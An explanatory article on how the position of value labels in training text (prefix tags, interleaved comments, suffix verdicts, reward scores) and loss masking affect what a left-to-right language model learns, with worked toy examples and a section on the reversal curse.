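# Where value labels sit in training text and how their position shapes what a language model learns

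## What a value signal in training text is

A large language model learns from text that its developers collect, mostly from the web, and its quality varies widely. A value signal is a mark in the training text that indicates how good, safe, reliable or desirable some of the text is. It can be a single word, a score, a sentence of criticism, or a web address that suggests the quality of the page. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, an early proposal for labelling training text, gives the everyday examples of spoiler warnings, "not suitable for work" tags on forums, and film ratings from G to R.

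Everyday marks such as spoiler warnings nearly always come before the content they describe, because readers need them first. In training text, the mark can go before the text, inside it or after it. Most language models process text from left to right, so the mark's position determines which words a model learns to predict with the mark already in its context.

### One post in four versions

Suppose a forum post reads, "The library closes at six on Fridays. Only an idiot would miss the sign. Bring your card." A developer who wants a model to learn the useful information but not the habit of calling people idiots could keep the post and mark it instead of deleting it. Here are four ways to mark it, with the added words in italics.

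| Form of the signal | The post as it enters training |
|---|---|
| Tag in front | *Bad.* The library closes at six on Fridays. Only an idiot would miss the sign. Bring your card. |
| Comment in the middle | The library closes at six on Fridays. Only an idiot would miss the sign. *That insults people for an ordinary mistake.* Bring your card. |
| Verdict at the end | The library closes at six on Fridays. Only an idiot would miss the sign. Bring your card. *Unsafe: insult.* |
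| Reward score | The library closes at six on Fridays. Only an idiot would miss the sign. Bring your card. *Reward: 2 out of 10.* |

The tag in front is a prefix label, and the verdict at the end is a suffix label. Interleaved commentary is anything placed between parts of a document, from a one-word tag to a written reflection. A reward token is a grade, usually a number, for an output or an action. The term "reward token" describes what the label contains and doesn't specify its position. The grade in the last row comes after the post, but a developer could also put it first.

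Whether a mark comes "before" or "after" also depends on which stretch of text it describes. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a good or bad tag before every sentence or line of code, so most tags are in the middle of a document but still come before the text they describe. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) put a short safety verdict after each segment of a document, so each verdict comes after the segment it describes and before the next one.

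### Tokens and the prediction task

Before a model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often one token, and a rare word is often several. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture describes byte-pair encoding, a widely used method that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Developers can also add special tokens that don't stand for ordinary text, such as one that marks the end of a document or one that means "bad". A new special token has no meaning to the model until training, when the model learns what to associate with it from where the developers put it, whereas a label in plain words, such as "unsafe", also carries the associations the model has learned for that word elsewhere.

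The training task is next-token prediction. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, on the basis of the tokens so far, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that really comes next. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss. For this task, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, reduce it to the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. For the token xᵢ in a text of T tokens:

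ℓᵢ = −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

Suppose the model has the text up to "Only an" and gives "idiot" a probability of 0.02 (the numbers here are invented). The loss at that position is about 3.9, whereas a probability of 0.10 would have made it about 2.3. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. If "Bad." appears at the start of posts like this one, the model can learn to give "idiot" a higher probability when the tag is present than when it is absent.

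During training, the model always gets the true preceding text, whatever it predicted. To write new text, it picks a token according to its own probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. This gives the prefix label a practical advantage over a verdict on the finished text, because a user can type "Good." before the model has written anything.

### Causal attention

The model's left-to-right habit comes from a rule about attention. Attention is the step in which the model builds a representation of each token, a list of numbers, by mixing in information from other tokens. In the textbook's chapter on the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) first give a simplified version in which the result for token i is a weighted sum:

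aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, for all j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the representation of token j, and the weight αᵢⱼ is how much it contributes to token i. The condition j ≤ i makes the attention causal, meaning that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. GPT, Claude and Llama are left-to-right models, so they have this restriction. Some networks, such as BERT, an older kind of model used mostly for classification, lack it, and their tokens can draw on a label at the end of a text as easily as one at the start.

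In the table, the model sees "Bad." before it predicts the word "idiot" only in the version with a tag in front. In the other three versions, the mark comes after the insult and can't inform that prediction. The comment in the middle can still inform the prediction of "Bring your card", but the verdict and the score come after the whole post, so they can't inform the prediction of any of its words. In these three versions, the model must also predict the comment, the verdict or the score from text that already contains the insult.

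### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Every token thus does two jobs in training, which Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, call its target role and its context role. First the model learns to predict the token, then it learns to use the token in predicting what follows. Loss masking removes the first job and keeps the second. If mᵢ is 1 for the tokens that the developers want to leave out and 0 for all others, the loss becomes

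L = Σ (1 − mᵢ) ℓᵢ

and the masked tokens remain readable as context. A more drastic option, which *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes alongside masking, is to replace the unwanted token with a blank special token as well. The model then never meets the word, at the price of a hole in the sentence.

What the model learns depends on whether the developer masks the label or the text. If the developer masks "Bad.", the model learns to use the tag but doesn't practise producing it. If the developer masks the insult and leaves the verdict in, the model practises judging the insult but not writing it. Masking a verdict at the very end of a post means the model learns almost nothing from it, because there are no later words in the post that the verdict could help predict. For this reason, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), which puts the same metadata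 before documents in some training runs and after them in others, masks the labels in front and trains on the labels at the end. The policy can also change during training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a large open model, reports training on prefix labels for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens and masking them from then on.

The table doesn't show that developers train models on sequences of fixed length, which seldom coincide with documents. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) reports that Llama 3 and Olmo 3, two openly released models, did most of their pretraining on sequences of 8,192 tokens. A sequence may hold several short documents or only part of a long one. When a document is split, a label at its start is missing from the later pieces unless the developers repeat it, as Fan and colleagues do. When documents share a sequence, a label at the end of one comes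 just before an unrelated document, and the model can use it when predicting that document's words. Gao, Wettig and colleagues prevent this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) by blocking attention between documents.

### Who writes the labels

Nobody can grade trillions of tokens by hand. The easiest labels to get are facts that already come with a document. Gao and colleagues use the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, which many collections of web text record anyway.

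Other labels need a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories or gives it a score. Korbak and colleagues used three automatic scorers: a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal data such as phone numbers, and a style checker for Python code. Small classifiers are often trained on labels from a larger language model. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained their safety classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. The quality scores in Fan and colleagues' experiments come from a simple statistical model trained on 410,000 web samples that Llama 3 had graded for educational value. When the signal is prose, a language model has to write it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, used one to write first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, on documents in light of a list of principles.

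All of these sources produce some wrong labels, which affect training wherever they appear. For example, a toxicity classifier might flag a post recommending Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. As a prefix, the wrong label teaches the model that book recommendations are a typical kind of bad text, while as a suffix it teaches the model to judge such posts wrongly. A mistaken comment in the middle of the post teaches the model to imitate a bad judgment and also misleads it about the text that follows. Web addresses are rarely wrong about where a page came from, but they can still be misleading about its quality because good sites sometimes host bad pages.

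Some of the errors are systematic. Jurafsky and Martin note that toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of minority dialects such as African American English. Others follow from a deliberate choice. Maini and colleagues score text in two ways and keep the more alarming score, because they would rather flag too much text as unsafe than too little. Sometimes it is unclear whether there is an error at all. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of its safety classifier's apparent mistakes were due to debatable reference labels. Such labels are unsurprising when the definition of toxicity that Korbak and colleagues adopt depends on whether a comment is "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion".

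The size of the labelled unit also matters. In the first row of the table, "Bad." applies to the library's closing time as well as the insult. Korbak and colleagues score single sentences, partly because their toxicity classifier was trained on short comments. They also use the same scorers to grade the trained models' output. This keeps the measurement consistent with the training, but if a scorer misses some kind of insult in the training text, it will also miss it in the models' output.

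### Position and timing

A label's position in a sequence is separate from the stage of training at which the labelled text appears. Developers train a model in stages, starting with pretraining, which is next-token prediction on a huge and varied collection of text. Post-training turns the result into an assistant through fine-tuning on example conversations and often through reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Midtraining comes between the two. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition and reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between the other two, usually with more specialised data such as code and mathematics. Minder and colleagues use it for the cooldown, the last part of pretraining.

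The stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the smaller version of Olmo 3 had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining and 45 billion of post-training, so post-training made up less than one per cent of the total. The midtraining figure includes a final 50 billion tokens that, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), were used to accustom the model to long documents. A label that appears only in post-training can therefore be attached to far fewer texts than one that appears from the start.

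*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) studies timing directly, but experiments on labels often change more than one thing at once. Gao and colleagues put web addresses in front of documents for the first 90 per cent of training and leave them off for the last 10, so their method combines a position with a schedule. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) keeps the same proportions but spreads the unlabelled documents evenly over the whole run. When Minder and colleagues move their reflections from the whole of pretraining to midtraining alone, they also change the loss mask. In the early version the model trains on both document and reflection, while in the late version it trains only on the reflection, with the document as context. Even Fan and colleagues, who hold the metadata fixed and vary its position, also change the mask, for the reason given above.

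### Writing and recognising

A developer wants to know which label positions change what the model writes, which change what it can recognise, and which change both. To test what a model writes, an experimenter has it generate a few thousand texts and counts the insults. To test what it recognises, the experimenter gives it a finished post and looks at the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Jurafsky and Martin describe using this method to classify sentiment, where the model is given a sentence, asked for its sentiment, and checked for whether "positive" or "negative" gets the higher probability. The same method works with "safe" and "unsafe".

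A model could in principle label every insult correctly and still produce insults as often as before. It could also write politely after the label "Good." but be unable to identify a rude post. But the same parameters produce both the text and the label, so practice at one task may well carry over to the other.

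## How position changes the probabilities and the gradients

Take a text x and a label y, such as "good" or "bad". A labelled training set defines a joint probability p(x, y), the chance that an item drawn at random is that text with that label. There are two ways to split it:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x)

A left-to-right model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the label's position determines how the model splits the joint probability of a text x and its label y. If the label comes first, the model learns how common each label is, p(y), and what texts with that label are like, p(x | y). If the label comes last, the model learns what texts are like in general, p(x), and how probable each label is given the finished text, p(y | x).

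The two products are equal, so a model that had learned either pair of factors perfectly could work out the other pair. Its total loss on a labelled text would also be the same in both orders, but distributed differently across the tokens. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with sums such as 3 × 4 = 12. A model reading forwards has a loss of about 2.2 on both the 3 and the 4, because each could be any of nine digits, and no loss on the answer. A model reading backwards has a loss of 1.91 on the 2, 1.10 on the 1, 1.39 on the 4 and zero on the 3, which gives the same total of 4.4.

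Real models learn imperfectly, so the order in which they predict tokens can affect their loss. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that every order of prediction is valid but some are easier to model. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained the same 405-million-parameter network on ordinary text and on text with its tokens reversed. The final loss was higher on reversed text, by 0.76 per cent in English and 2.65 per cent in French. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that the training objective has no preferred direction. If so, the gap must come from how easily a network learns each set of predictions.

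A backward model can have a higher loss than a forward model and still do better on some tasks. In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 2 and 8 billion parameters in both directions. The backward models had losses 2.1 to 2.4 per cent higher but did better on 4 of 11 multiple-choice tests. The researchers' main explanation is that models tend to do better in the direction with less uncertainty. When they trained models only on four-digit multiplication, the forward model picked the right product 99.8 per cent of the time. A backward model, which scored each product by how well the two factors could be predicted from it, was right 59.7 per cent of the time. A trained model may also fail to use a fact in the opposite direction from the one it learned, which is called the reversal curse. All these experiments reverse whole texts, so they don't measure the effect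 of moving one label, but they show that orders with the same joint probability can produce different models.

### The insult example

Suppose that 10 per cent of the texts in a training set are bad. Half of the bad texts contain an insult, and so do 1 per cent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 texts, that gives:

| | Insult | No insult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Good | 9 | 891 | 900 |
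| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

A model that learns these frequencies from unlabelled text produces an insult 5.9 per cent of the time. If the developer puts the labels before the text and later prompts the model with "Good.", the rate falls to 1 per cent. If the labels come at the end, the model writes the text before any label appears, so the rate is still 5.9 per cent. The model then labels an insulting text bad with probability 50/59, or 0.847.

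The total loss on a bad text with an insult is 3.00 whether the label comes first or last. When the label comes first, "bad" contributes 2.30 because it is rare, and the insult contributes 0.69. When the label comes last, the insult contributes 2.83 and the label only 0.17.

A developer can still get good text from the suffix model by generating texts with their labels and keeping only those labelled good. The model labels 90 per cent of its texts good, so each kept text takes an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, tries. Of every 900 kept texts, 9 contain an insult, the same 1 per cent as with the prefix. The match is exact only if the developer samples each label according to its probability. A developer who always took the more probable label would discard every text with an insult, since such a text has a 0.847 probability of being labelled bad, but would keep all the bad texts without one.

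Rejection takes few tries here because good text is common. Getting a text labelled bad would take ten tries on average, and getting one with a label that applies to one text in a thousand would take a thousand. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) describe the general problem in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. Next-token training makes it easy to sample a sequence from start to end, but sampling a beginning to fit a given ending is usually intractable. They fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning to approximate the distribution they want, which adds another round of training.

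The prefix model is instead inconvenient for classifying a finished text, because the developer has to run the text through the model once under each label. For each label, the developer then multiplies the label's frequency by the probability the model gives the text. For an insult, this gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for bad and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for good. The probability of bad is therefore 0.05/0.059, which is again 0.847.

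### Where the gradients go

The training program adjusts the parameters by following the gradient, which records how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. For a text of T tokens, the two losses are:

Label in front: L = −log p(y) − Σ log p(xᵢ | y, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Label at the end: L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − log p(y | x₁, …, x_T)

If the label y comes before the text, it appears in the loss of every text token, whereas a label at the end appears only in the last loss term and leaves the text losses exactly as they would be without a label.

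The insult example shows what this does to the model. Treat the insult as a single prediction to which the model gives probability p. With cross-entropy loss, each text that contains the insult pushes the model's score for it up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and each text that doesn't pushes it down by an amount proportional to p. When the labels come at the end, 59 texts push up and 941 push down, and the pushes cancel when

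59(1 − p) = 941p, so p = 0.059

Without labels in front, each of the 50 insults in bad texts raises p, the probability of an insult, by the same amount as each of the 9 in good texts. With labels in front, the model can learn a separate probability for each label. After "Bad.", there are 50 texts with an insult and 50 without, so p settles at 0.5. After "Good.", there are 9 with and 891 without, so p settles at 0.01.

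The suffix label still affects how the model processes the text, by way of the hidden states, the representations that the model builds for each token at each layer. The model predicts the label from the hidden state of the last text token, which draws on the hidden states before it, so the label's loss sends a gradient back through all of them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate this effect from the rest by imagining that each position i has its own copy θᵢ of the parameters. The gradient is then a double sum:

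∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇_θᵢ ℓⱼ, for all j ≥ i

Here ℓⱼ is the loss on the prediction made at position j. The terms with j = i train position i to make its own prediction, and the terms with j > i train it to be useful for predictions at later positions.

A one-token suffix label adds one next-token loss, whose gradient reaches back through the whole text. This loss can train the model to represent "idiot" in a way that makes the label easy to predict, but it doesn't directly train the model to make "idiot" less probable. Because models use the same parameters at every position, a change that improves the label prediction may also shift the text predictions, though the label's loss doesn't specify in which direction. With a prefix label, gradients run from the loss on every text token back to the label. A 300-token post therefore gives the model 300 predictions from which to learn what "Bad." goes with,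 whereas a one-token suffix label gives it only one.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much models rely on the backward-reaching terms. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had a loss of 3.28 when trained with the terms and 3.40 without them. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Most of what later positions needed was therefore already in the earlier hidden states, because it also helped with the immediate prediction. But the terms were essential in an artificial task that required preparing a calculation in advance. Without them, the model did no better on the hardest version than always answering zero. Among models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the terms also mattered more in larger ones. A verdict on a long post may depend on them more than an ordinary next word does, but Wu and colleagues didn't test verdicts separately.

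A comment in the middle of a document acts as a suffix to the text before it and a prefix to the text after it. In the library post, the comment's loss sends gradients back through the hidden state of "idiot", but the comment doesn't change the probability the model assigns to that word. The comment does affect the predictions of the later words "Bring your card", and their losses send gradients back to it. A developer who wants comments to change how documents continue therefore has to place them before the end of the document.

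### What masking removes

Loss masking removes terms from these sums. The table lists what the model is still trained to predict in each case, where A is the part of a document before a comment and B is the part after it.

| Position of the label | Nothing masked | Label masked | Text masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the text | How common each label is; text given label | Text given label | How common each label is |
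| Between A and B | A; comment given A; B given A and comment | A; B given A and comment | Comment given A |
| After the text | Text; label given text | Text | Label given text |

If the developer masks the loss on a label at the end of a text and nothing follows the label, the gradient is the same as for the unlabelled text. Masking the loss on a label before the text removes much less of the label's effect, because the losses on the text still depend on the label.

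Masking is simple to implement. The code for *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) copies the token sequence as the list of correct answers, then overwrites the masked positions with −100, a value that the loss calculation skips. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) uses masking to let a model read dangerous material without training it to write such material. The method masks the high-risk tokens and trains the model as usual on the low-risk tokens around them, so safe text that comes after a dangerous passage still teaches the model what the passage means.

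A mask can also be partial. Developers who fine-tune a model on instructions usually mask the prompts and train it only on the responses. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compares different weights on the two parts across five models and finds that a low-to-moderate weight on the prompt works better than none. A partial weight on a value label would still train the model to predict the label, but would keep the label from dominating the loss. This may not help as it does with prompts, which are usually much longer than labels and more varied in wording.

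### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Statisticians studied the same choice long before language models existed. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) explains that a discriminative classifier estimates p(y | x) directly, whereas a generative classifier models the texts in each class, p(x | y), and uses Bayes' rule to get a label. Training a model with labels in front makes it a generative classifier, while training it with labels at the end makes it a discriminative one, which also learns to write unlabelled text unless the developer masks the text.

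Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, moved a label from one end of the text to the other while keeping the model's architecture and size the same. They trained small models from scratch on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not. They also measured each model's accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst, such as toxic comments about a particular demographic, where a cue that usually predicts the label is misleading.

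| What the model trains on | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, with the label in front | 79.8 | 61.4 |
| Text, then the label at the end | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Only the label at the end | 91.4 | 35.7 |

Putting the label at the end gave much better accuracy overall but much worse accuracy on the hardest group. Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute this to shortcuts. Once a model can predict the label from an easy cue, the label's loss on most comments falls close to zero, and so does the gradient it needs to learn subtler cues. They measured this pattern in the discriminative model, where the label comes last. In the model with labels in front, which has to predict every word given the label and so can't rely on one cue, the gradients rose slightly during training.

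The second and third rows are more surprising, because learning to write the comments made almost no difference to how well the model labelled them. The text losses in the second row don't vanish either, but they contain no label, so they don't train the model to connect the rest of the comment with toxicity. This is evidence against the idea that learning to write text automatically improves a model's ability to label it, at least for small models trained on one dataset.

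Putting the label first isn't always better. When Li, Kumar and Pathak made the genuine signal less consistent in a simplified mathematical setting, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one on both ordinary and difficult cases.

Which label position works better also depends on the amount of training data. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained models of up to 12 layers from scratch on nine datasets, including film reviews, news and hate speech, with training sets from 128 examples upwards. Labels in front generally gave better and steadier results when data were scarce, and labels at the end did better when data were plentiful. This resembles a 2001 result for much simpler classifiers, in which generative ones learned faster but discriminative ones ended with fewer errors.

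Kasa and colleagues tested their models on damaged text and found that neither label position was more robust overall. In the 12-layer models, replacing 22 per cent of the tokens with random ones cut the score of the model with labels at the end by a tenth, while the model with labels in front fell that far only at 29 per cent. When they deleted tokens instead, the same drop took 47 per cent for the model with labels at the end and 38 per cent for the model with labels in front.

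All these scores measure recognition, so they give little evidence of how often a model writes insults. They also come from networks far smaller than a modern language model and trained only on labelled examples. In pretraining, a developer has plenty of text but may have few reliable labels, so it isn't obvious which of Kasa and colleagues' regimes applies. Labels at the end can also be useful for more than classification, since Fan and colleagues found that predicting appended metadata can speed up pretraining.

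### Instructions and repeated text

The order of a prompt also affects a trained model's accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 left-to-right models multiple-choice questions about short passages. Average accuracy was 69.3 per cent when the passage came before the question and answer options, but 54.5 per cent when it came after them, about the same as with no passage.

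Accuracy was lower in the unfavourable order because the model built its representations of the options before it reached the passage, and later tokens can't revise them. Ok and Lee tested this by blocking attention from the options to the passage in the favourable order, which cut accuracy to 42.5 per cent. Repeating the options after the passage in the unfavourable order raised it to 62.8 per cent. The models could still repeat the options at least as accurately in the unfavourable order, so failure to recall them doesn't explain the gap. An unfamiliar format wasn't the main cause either, because five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

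The model processes text with a suffix label the same way it processes the options. It can compare the text with the label once it has read both, but it processes the text before it sees the label.

Repeating the whole prompt lets every token in the second copy draw on the entire first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried this on seven commercial models and found significant gains in 47 of 70 tests and no significant losses. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help. When they asked the models to reason step by step, the benefit nearly disappeared, with 5 gains, 1 loss and 22 ties. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) suggests this is because reasoning models often restate the prompt on their own. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, kept most of the gain by repeating only the tokens that the model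 had found hardest to predict.

Repeating the text after a suffix label would do little to help the model learn from the label. The second copy would have the label in its context, but the model could predict most of that copy by repeating the first.

In *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to translate and summarise with the instruction either before or after the input. The models usually did better with the instruction after the input, right before the response. For language pairs that the models hadn't been fine-tuned on, the average gain was between 0.7 and 1.9 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, and the largest single gain was 9.7. In 1,000 English-to-Chinese translations, the share with invented content or a failure to translate fell from 4.8 to 1.7 per cent.

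Liu and colleagues support this with a derivation from Bayes' rule. They trained only on the response, and for an instruction placed after the input they arrive at

p(response | input, instruction) ∝ p(response) p(instruction | response, input)

With the instruction first, the last factor becomes p(input | response, instruction). They conclude that putting the instruction later makes the model focus on it more. The argument is weak, because the left-hand side is the same in both orders, so a perfect learner would give the same response. It also assumes that input and response are independent when there is no instruction, which is hardly true of a sentence and its translation. Their simpler explanation fits the results better: models attend more to nearby tokens, so they give less weight to an instruction that comes before a long input. This applies to prefix labels too, since a tag at the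 top of a long document may influence the last paragraph less than the first.

However, *BAMBOO* (2023), a set of tests with long texts, finds that the best position varies with the task and the model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the largest model translated slightly worse between English and German on one of the two test sets when the instruction came last. The instruction comes before the response in both of their formats, so moving it changes how well the model uses it. But if a value label is moved to the end of the text, the model can't use it to predict any of that text.

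### Attention in both directions

These effects depend on causal attention. Kasa and colleagues note that the label's placement makes no difference in theory for BERT and other models that read in both directions. The same is true of text diffusion models, which start from a fully hidden text and fill it in over several steps. A developer could put the label "good" at the end of the hidden text and have such a model fill in the rest.

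Prefix attention is a compromise in which the model reads the prompt in both directions and then writes from left to right. In *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023), Ding, Levinboim and colleagues found that models learn better from examples in the prompt when all the examples can attend to each other. *Bitune* (2024) adds bidirectional reading of the instruction to existing left-to-right models, and the average score rose from 46.9 to 49.7 for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 71.1 to 72.7 for one with 8 billion. But *Project Ariadne* (2026), which trains models to plan chemical syntheses, reports no overall benefit and keeps ordinary causal attention.

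With prefix attention, a verdict placed after a bad text in the prompt could alter the hidden states of the text, and through them whatever the model wrote next. But training can't teach the model to predict the prompt's words in the usual way, because each word is already visible to the positions before it. The verdict could therefore improve how the model reads the text, but it would not train the model to write the text in light of the verdict.

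## The reversal curse and the direction of learned associations

A prefix label trains a model to predict the text from the label, and a suffix label trains it to predict the label from the text. If learning one direction also taught the other, the label's position would matter much less. Researchers have studied this question most closely with simple facts. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that models that had learned "A is B" from their training text often couldn't answer a question that needed "B is A".

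### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues needed facts that could not be in any model's training data, so they had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They divided the facts into sets of 30. In one set the name always came before the description, in a second it always came after, and a third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such statements are reversible. They added 30 paraphrases of each fact, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on all the sets, and then tested it on the facts given in only one order, using wording that was not in the training data. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows.

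| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order (%) | Accuracy in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0 is lower than the 96.7 partly because it is harder to match a description exactly than a name.

A model could score zero and still have learned something, since the right name might have become more probable without becoming the most probable. The researchers therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models. Neither a larger dataset of 40,000 documents nor switching to the Llama model helped.

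The same thing happened with instructions. Llama models trained on sentences of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" later gave the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time. When the sentences had the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", accuracy stayed below 7 per cent, probably no better than chance.

The researchers also tested real facts by asking GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, for example that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than the tests on invented facts, because the researchers couldn't check how often GPT-4's training text stated the facts in each order.

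As a control, they put the statement in the prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked GPT-3 to reverse it. Versions from 350 million to 175 billion parameters scored 100 per cent, apart from one score of 96.7. The models could therefore make the inference when the fact was in the prompt, but not when they had to retrieve it from their parameters. Weaker models can fail even with the fact in the prompt. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), GPT-2 is told that the son of Michael is John and still ranks a wrong name above Michael as John's father.

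### Recent models

Many facts appear in both orders somewhere on the web, so a model trained on enough text can answer reversed questions without reversing an association it learned in one order. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for what comes second in the Wikipedia text, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. A reverse question gives the club and asks for the band.

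The results cover only facts that a model could reproduce when given the original passage up to the answer. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of these when the question was direct and 74 per cent when it was reversed. All but one of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

The gap in ordinary use is therefore much smaller than it was for GPT-4 in 2023, although the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The original failure persists in controlled training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on new facts, many of them in both orders and the rest in only one. After ordinary next-token training, the model's accuracy was near zero on the reverse of the facts it had seen in only one order.

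Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. A simpler explanation is that when "Oasis" is among the options, the model can go from Oasis to the club, the direction it learned, and check whether the club matches. Reasoning may help in a similar way, if the model lists several bands and checks each one.

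### Why the reverse direction goes untrained

If we ignore the word "is", the loss on the sentence "A is B" is −log p(A) − log p(B | A). Answering the reversed question requires p(A | B). Bayes' rule gives this as p(A) p(B | A) / p(B), but next-token training doesn't require the model to do that calculation. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on the sentence may add information about B to the model's representation of A. The loss contains no prediction of A from B, so it gives no incentive to add information about A to the representation of B.

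Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, work this out for a very small model that predicts one token from one other token. In the simplest case, the model has a table of weights in which Θᵢⱼ is the score for token j after token i. Training it on the pair (i, j) gives the gradients

∂ℓ/∂Θᵢⱼ = −(1 − p(j | i)) and ∂ℓ/∂Θⱼᵢ = 0

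Each training step therefore raises the weight from i to j by 1 − p, as in the insult example, and does not change the weight from j to i.

They then prove a more general result for a model whose tokens have fixed random vectors. The model trains on many pairs in both orders and on one pair in the forward order only. If L is the training loss and Lʳ is the loss on the missing reverse pair, then at every time t

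Lʳ(t) / Lʳ(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss can fall to a thousandth of its starting value while the reverse loss stays above 93 per cent of its own. The researchers prove a similar asymmetry for transformers with one layer, under some assumptions, and confirm it by experiment in deeper ones. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) looks at the solution that training ends with and finds that, after forward-only training, the part of the weight matrix that would hold the reverse facts is zero.

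Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat reversal as one case of a wider problem. The tokens in a text of length D can be predicted in D! orders, and a model can predict very well in the order it was trained on but poorly in the others. Their example is a database in which each footballer's name comes before the player's position and nationality. A model could memorise every entry and still invent names when asked for players of a given nationality. Documents with labels in front have the same structure, with the label in place of the name.

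Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, show that the training objective can't be the whole explanation. They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on facts in which each person or thing was a single unit with its own learned vector, presenting some facts in both orders and others in only one. The models learned to reverse the one-way facts, with a mean reciprocal rank (1 when the right answer always comes first) between 0.81 and 0.975. When each person instead had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0 per cent.

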